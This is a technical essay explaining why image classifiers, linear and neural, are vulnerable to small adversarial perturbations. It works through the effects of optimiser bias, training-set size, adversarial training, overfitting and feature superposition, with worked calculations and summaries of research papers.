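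Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, in proportion to their effect on the loss. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest effect at each step. On separable data, gradient descent tends toward the boundary with the largest L2 margin, and coordinate descent tends toward the one with the largest L-infinity margin. Faghri and colleagues connect this tendency to robustness, since a classifier with a wider margin in a given norm is more robust in that norm on the training data.

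Suppose the training set for the 101-coordinate problem contains just two inputs, the class averages μ and −μ, and all the weights start at zero. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then moves the weights straight along μ. Coordinate descent always picks the first coordinate, because its average is the largest. Adversarial training by gradient descent moves along μ with each coordinate reduced by ε. The following figures are our own calculation, and the last two columns assume new inputs with the usual noise:

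| Training | Weak weight relative to strong | L-infinity distance from class average to boundary | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.10 | 0.36 | 98.0% | 14.4% |
| Gradient descent, adversarial with ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 98.4% | 47% |
| Coordinate descent | 0 | 2 | 97.1% | 93.3% |

All three classifiers label both training inputs correctly and can reach zero training loss. The one learned by coordinate descent has the widest L-infinity margin, without any adversarial training. But it is the least accurate of the three on new inputs under a small attack, because it doesn't use weak evidence that would have helped.

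Adversarial training reduces the optimiser's influence on which classifier is learned but does not remove it. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear models, the optimiser's implicit bias can significantly change how robust an adversarially trained classifier is.

In the half-noise problem, the damage came from fitting random images, but fitting the training data exactly can be harmful even without noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021) prove for linear regression and classification that a penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit can reduce the robust error even when every training label is correct.

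### Robustness needs more examples than accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning one that is accurate on clean data. They studied two Gaussian classes whose means the learner has to estimate. In this setting, a fixed number of examples is enough for high clean accuracy in any dimension, but the number needed for robustness against L-infinity attacks grows with the dimension d.

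Bhagoji and colleagues restate the result for noise with standard deviation 1 and averages of typical size d^(−1/4) in each coordinate. The number of examples needed for robustness then lies between a constant times ε²d/log d and a constant times ε²d. If ε is a fixed fraction of d^(−1/4), both bounds grow roughly as √d.

The gap between the limits arises because the original lower bound counts only cases where the adversary can make the two classes look identical to the learner, and leaves out cases where the attacked classes are merely hard to tell apart. Bhagoji and colleagues include these cases and derive the lowest robust error that any learning rule can achieve with n examples. If each coordinate of the true average has a typical size of 1/√m, this error is the same as for a learner who knows the averages exactly, but on a problem where every average is multiplied by √(n/(n + m)).

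The following figures are our own calculation from that formula, with 10,000 coordinates, averages of typical size 0.1 and an L-infinity attack of size 0.05:

| Training examples | Best possible clean accuracy | Best possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In a single training example, the sign of any one coordinate, adjusted for the class, matches the sign of the true average only about 53 percent of the time. Over 10,000 coordinates, this slight advantage adds up, and a classifier trained on that one example reaches 84 percent clean accuracy. But an adversary can shift every coordinate against its weight, including coordinates whose weights reflect only noise in the training example. Robustness requires enough data to identify the coordinates whose averages are larger than the perturbation.

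The best rule in this problem is still a linear classifier, so a more flexible learner would need just as many examples. The classifiers in the first rows are vulnerable because the training set is small, since a linear classifier built from the true averages would withstand the attack almost every time.

### When more data widens the gap

Whether enough data brings robust and ordinary training together depends on the strength of the adversary, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. They compare the two methods by their average loss on unperturbed test inputs. The loss is the score with its sign reversed, and each weight must lie between −W and W.

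If a coordinate's average is μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, its average over the training data, with the sign reversed for class −1, is an estimate of μ. Ordinary training gives the coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as this estimate. Adversarial training does the same if the estimate is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise gives the coordinate no weight.

With few examples, the training average is noisy and often exceeds ε by chance, so standard and adversarial training often give the coordinate the same weight. With more examples, the average settles near μ. If μ is larger than ε, both methods eventually give the coordinate full weight and the gap between them closes, though it may widen first. If μ is smaller than ε, adversarial training eventually gives the coordinate no weight, and the gap grows with every added example.

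The table below follows from this rule for μ = 1 and noise with standard deviation 2. It gives the gap as a share of Wμ, the average score of a classifier that gives the coordinate its full weight:

| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the published theorem, the limit for a strong adversary is twice Wμ. That would require adversarial training to choose a negative weight, but the paper's training rule leads to a weight of zero. The gap widens and narrows in the same pattern either way. As ε approaches μ from below, the gap widens for longer before it begins to close.

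The gap can grow even when adversarial training is working. When ε exceeds μ, an adversary can reverse the coordinate's average, so a robust classifier should ignore that coordinate. With more data, the learner ignores it more reliably, and clean performance suffers. Because Chen and colleagues measure scores, not error rates, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how many more test inputs the robust classifier gets wrong.

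### Does adversarial training still help when data are plentiful?

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* gives exact error rates for linear classifiers when the number of examples n and the dimension d are both large, with n/d fixed. The labels come from a true linear rule, possibly with noise, and the learner combines adversarial training with an L2 penalty.

If all the features have the same variance and are equally open to attack, adversarial training and ordinary training approach the same clean error and the same robust error as the amount of data grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as d/n. In this case the true weights minimize both errors, and ordinary training finds them with enough data.

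The result changes if some features are more robust than others. The paper compares defending mainly the robust features, mainly the fragile ones, or all features equally. These strategies lead to different classifiers even with unlimited data. Shifting the defence toward fragile features raises the clean error but reduces the share of correct decisions that an attack can flip. The paper proves that this shift lowers the total robust error if the attack is small enough. Defending all features equally also worked well, because the same perturbation does more damage to the fragile ones.

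An L2 penalty could not fully replace adversarial training in this model. Even with the penalty tuned for the lowest clean error, the result still depended on the ε used in training. For small ε, adversarial training acts approximately like a penalty on both the norm of the weights and its square. How strongly each is penalized depends on the data, in particular on the inputs that a perturbation pushes across the boundary.

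The squared loss used in regression shows more directly why the penalty depends on the data. If a linear prediction misses its target by e, the worst L2 perturbation increases the miss to |e| + ε‖w‖₂. Half the squared loss is then

½e² + ε‖w‖₂|e| + ½ε²‖w‖₂².

The last term is an ordinary L2 penalty. The middle term is stronger when the predictions are worse, so the effective penalty changes during training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses this process for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. With Gaussian inputs, the error evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary regression whose L2 penalty and learning rate both adjust during training. If training settles, the final weights solve an ordinary regression problem with a fixed L2 penalty.

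Adversarial training also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary regression without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version. These results concern regression, so they do not contradict the finding that an L2 penalty does not reproduce adversarial training in classification.

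### Which failures can better training remove?

Fragility is easiest to remove when it comes from fitting random training images. An L2 penalty on the original pixels removed almost all of the tilt in the half-noise problem. Adding enough training images should also help, because no linear boundary can fit an unlimited number of random labels.

More data also help when the weights are wrong only because the learner has estimated the class averages poorly. But more data cannot correct a training objective that does not account for the attack. In the 101-coordinate problem, a learner with unlimited data and no adversarial training would learn the most accurate classifier, which does badly under an L-infinity attack of size 0.5. Adversarial training with the right norm and budget would change this, but an L2 penalty would not.

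Some limits on robustness remain no matter how the classifier is trained. In the 101-coordinate problem, no classifier can resist the attack on every input. On the images of vertical and horizontal lines, a small brightness offset makes every error-free linear classifier fragile, though more flexible classifiers can be robust.

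## What the linear results explain about neural networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy studied linear classifiers to explain neural networks. They argued that networks have adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly near any given input, and that linear behaviour in many dimensions produces such examples. As evidence, they showed that a single small step along the signs of a network's gradient can change its prediction. The gradient is the vector g of each pixel's effect on the network's score at a particular input.

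### Where the inference is weak

If a network is nearly linear around an input x, a small perturbation r changes its score from f(x) to about f(x) + g·r. The gradient then plays the part of the weight vector, and the distance formula gives an estimate of the smallest flipping perturbation:

|f(x)| / ‖g‖∗.

Suppose two networks both give an image a score of 2, but the gradient has length 20 in one and 0.2 in the other. The estimated L2 distances to the boundary are 0.1 and 10. Both networks may be equally close to linear, so near-linearity makes the distance easy to estimate without making it small.

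The half-noise images and the enlarged digits show that a linear classifier can have thousands of input dimensions and still be robust. This undermines the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Even if a network resembles a linear classifier near each input, that linear classifier could be a robust one.

Some causes of fragility in linear classifiers also do not apply to networks. The limit set by the distance between class averages requires the average score of a class to equal the score of its average input. This holds for a linear classifier, which uses the same weight vector for every input. It need not hold for a network, even one that is nearly linear around every input, because the gradient can differ from one input to the next. For example, the gradient of the quadratic classifier for four-pixel line images is (1, 1, −1, −1) when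 the left column is lit and (−1, −1, 1, 1) when the right column is lit, although both images belong to the same class.

Other causes of vulnerability in linear classifiers may also apply to neural networks, but they do not depend on linearity. A curved decision boundary can lie close to the data, just as a tilted flat one can. If the classes are two Gaussian distributions that an adversary can push together, every classifier is vulnerable.

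Networks are also only approximately linear. An attacker gains nothing by taking many small steps against a two-class linear classifier, but against networks, attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step work better than single-step attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that local non-linearity matters too.

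The remaining similarity is that small chosen perturbations fool both kinds of model. But this vulnerability has more than one cause even among linear classifiers, as the line images and the half-noise problem showed. The perturbations can also look different. Tanay and Griffin point out that the visible changes to 3s and 7s that fool a linear classifier do not resemble the faint noise that fools GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs.

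### Does a deeper network resist better?

Fawzi and colleagues extended their own explanation, low flexibility, to convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers. They trained these on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, adding each layer on top of the previous network and keeping the earlier layers fixed. Where necessary, they stopped training early so that all three networks had an error of about 35 percent. This removed the difference in accuracy that made their SVM results hard to interpret.

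Robustness here is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. It rose substantially as networks went from one layer to two and only slightly from two to three, and none of these networks was really robust. Changing the number of filters in a one-layer network had almost no effect. On ImageNet, the much deeper networks VGG-16 and VGG-19 changed their predictions after perturbations averaging 0.3 percent of the image's length.

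For comparison, the linear SVM for aeroplanes and cars withstood changes averaging about 4 percent. The tasks are too different to compare fairly, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and an adversary needs to reach only the nearest wrong one. Still, the VGG networks were not robust, even though they are far more flexible than any linear classifier.

The experiment modestly supports the idea that adding depth makes shallow networks more robust. It more weakly supports low flexibility as the general cause of fragility, because adding filters also makes a network more flexible but did not improve robustness. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility is hard to quantify for networks. Without a measure of it, one can always say that a fragile network was not flexible enough for its task. Because of early stopping, the networks may also have differed in how long they trained, not only in depth.

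### The overfitting hypothesis

Tanay and Griffin suspect nearly the opposite problem, that deep networks overfit. They propose that the networks' adversarial examples are of type 2, which affects linear classifiers whose boundaries tilt further than accuracy requires. Because a network's boundary is curved, they suggest a non-linear form of tilting, in which overfitting brings the boundary close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

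Their evidence is that the SVM that fitted random images was vulnerable to faint, noise-like perturbations similar to those that fool GoogLeNet. This is also an inference from a shared symptom, so it is open to the same objection they raise against the linear explanation.

If the hypothesis is right, suitable regularisation might fix the problem. But in their linear experiments, an L2 penalty limited the tilt only when the classifier worked on raw pixels, and most layers of a deep network work on features that earlier layers have computed. They admit that "we do not know how to effectively regularise deep networks yet", and that it may not be possible. Networks usually have more adjustable parameters than training images, so they might be fundamentally vulnerable.

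### Do the perturbations leave the data?

If a classifier tilts toward low-variance directions, its adversarial perturbations should move images off the data manifold, the thin surface in image space that real images occupy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using artificial images whose manifold they knew exactly. They made the images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They then trained convolutional networks on these images and attacked them with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.3.

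For each successful attack, they looked for the image on the manifold, with the same letter and font, that was closest to the perturbed image. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

This agrees with the tilting hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it, because a perturbation unrelated to the manifold would also leave it nearly at a right angle. With the letter and font fixed, the artificial images vary in only about six ways, while image space has 784 dimensions, so a random direction has roughly 9 percent of its length along the manifold (√(6/784)).

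Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed the transformation of a letter, or the internal code of a model that generates images, rather than the pixels directly. This produced meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. These examples were harder to find than ordinary ones, and they became rarer as more training data lowered the test error. The researchers conclude that they are generalisation errors. A classifier's tilt toward directions in which the data hardly vary cannot explain them, because the altered images differ from the originals in the ways that real images differ from each other.

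Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a clothing-image dataset. They measured how far each adversarial example lay from an approximate manifold learned by a generative model. On all three datasets, the examples that fooled adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those that fooled ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

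They conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt toward low-variance directions. They checked this directly only on two-dimensional data from two Gaussian classes, where the ordinary network's boundary was tilted and adversarial training straightened it. On real images, they measured where the perturbed images ended up but did not measure the boundary's orientation.

The linear results suggest that the conjecture is too simple. In the earlier example of birds and insects, the classifier that best resisted small attacks relied entirely on the low-variance feature. Robust training should reduce reliance on a low-variance direction when the signal there is small compared with the perturbation, but not in general.

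### Is overfitting to blame?

If overfitting makes networks vulnerable, more training data should make them more robust, because it normally reduces overfitting. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. Test error fell with more data, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They reached the same conclusion on photographs of faces, using the average size of the perturbation instead of the success rate.

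This is the strongest evidence here against the overfitting hypothesis, but it does not rule the hypothesis out. Test error is a poor measure of overfitting in directions where test images hardly vary, as in the half-noise problem. Perhaps 40,000 images were still too few to correct the boundary in those directions. More data did improve robustness with adversarial training, which matched the accuracy of ordinary training when given about 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

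*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* identifies a cause of tilting that does not involve overfitting. It considers a network with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie in a linear subspace. Gradient descent never changes the part of each hidden unit's weights that is perpendicular to this subspace, so that part keeps its random starting value, as happened with the copied pixels earlier.

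Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, of which ℓ contain no data, and that k of the m hidden units are active for a given input. With standard starting weights, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data very probably has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

If half the units are active and half the dimensions are empty, this is 0.35. The paper also proves that a single direction, added or subtracted depending on the input, can flip the prediction for every input in the subspace if there are enough empty dimensions relative to the number of hidden units.

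The proof guarantees small perturbations only in very high dimension. In the same example, if half the active units raise the score and half lower it, the guaranteed perturbation is at most 64 times the score. By comparison, a 784-dimensional input with coordinates of about size 1 has a length of only 28. The result also requires data that are exactly flat. Real images come close, since 153 directions account for 95 percent of the variance in MNIST and 216 in CIFAR-10, but the images also vary somewhat in the other directions.

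The mechanism still supports Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that the boundary lies close to the data in directions where the data do not vary, but it undermines their explanation that training fits noise in those directions. Training ignores those directions, so more images from the same subspace would not help. This may be part of the reason extra data did so little for Stutz and colleagues' networks, although they trained with a small penalty on the weights that should have reduced the effect. Leftover weights can affect linear classifiers too, so both kinds of model share this cause, but the cause is not linearity.

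Regularisation does work in this setting, because an L2 penalty gradually removes the leftover weights. Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. In an experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 directions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and with those perpendicular to the data, but made almost no difference for perturbations within the 32 directions. The theory covers a penalty on weights that act directly on the input, and Tanay and Griffin found that a penalty on those weights works.

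### Interference between features

In a more recent theory, adversarial vulnerability comes from how networks store information. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then have to share directions, which is called superposition, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

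A small example, not from the paper, shows how an adversary can use this. Suppose a network has to identify the largest of four numbers, x₁ to x₄, but can pass on only two values, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. These are the scores for classes 1 and 2, and their negatives are the scores for classes 3 and 4. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the network correctly picks class 1, which scores 0.6 to class 2's 0.5. Raising x₃ to 0.2 leaves x₁ the largest but lowers the score for class 1 to 0.4, so the network picks class 2.

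Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between features and compared it with the perturbations a standard attack found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

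When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. The main networks in these experiments were entirely linear whether or not they had superposition, so linearity cannot explain the difference in vulnerability. The result fits Vilucchio and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier aligned with a linear true rule has no consistent attacks.

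The theory also suggests why an attack on one network often fools another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features the same way, 98 percent of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5 percent of attacks transferred.

For real photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They then measured how well the overlaps between classes in the output layer predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target:

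| Dimensions per class | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 |

Interference also appeared without a narrow layer. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty that helps against leftover weights may therefore make interference worse.

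These correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not how small it can be, so they do not show that interference made the transformers easier to fool. At the lowest weight decay, overlaps in the output layer predicted little of the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their account, linearity enables gradient-based attacks, but the vulnerability comes from interference, which determines which directions are sensitive.

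### Classes that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues reject linearity as a sufficient explanation and study all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network gave the class a probability above 90 percent. They estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied, using a measure that equals n when the samples vary equally in n directions and not at all in the rest.

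CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. A standard network had 94.8 percent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy on them. The images it assigned to each class occupied about 3,060 dimensions, while the real images of a class occupied about 10. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people. The researchers argue that if a class fills nearly all of image space, every image must be close to it, so a small perturbation is enough to reach it.

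In a test of 18 networks with different levels of robustness, the more robust networks had classes with fewer dimensions, and random noise lay farther from those classes. Even the most robust networks used about 250 dimensions per class. Only a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as one for deer with 80 dimensions, produced samples that people could recognise.

The correlation does not establish which property causes the other. Robust networks also typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60 to 70 percent, while standard ones often exceed 95 percent. The 90 percent threshold therefore selects unusually confident images for the robust networks, which may account for part of the drop in dimension.

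A linear example shows that a class can fill image space without being close to the other class's data. Take 10,000-pixel images that are either all black or all white, and classify them by average brightness. We calculate that sampling as Salvatore and colleagues did would give each class a dimension of at least 9,999, although the real images within each class are identical. Random noise typically lies within an L2 distance of 0.3 from the boundary, because its average brightness is close to mid-grey. Both real images are 50 away, and an adversary would have to change every pixel by 0.5 to flip either one.

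Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise and from real images were strongly correlated in the networks they studied, so their explanation may still hold for those networks. But it cannot hold for all classifiers, because the brightness classifier is robust even though its classes fill almost all of image space.
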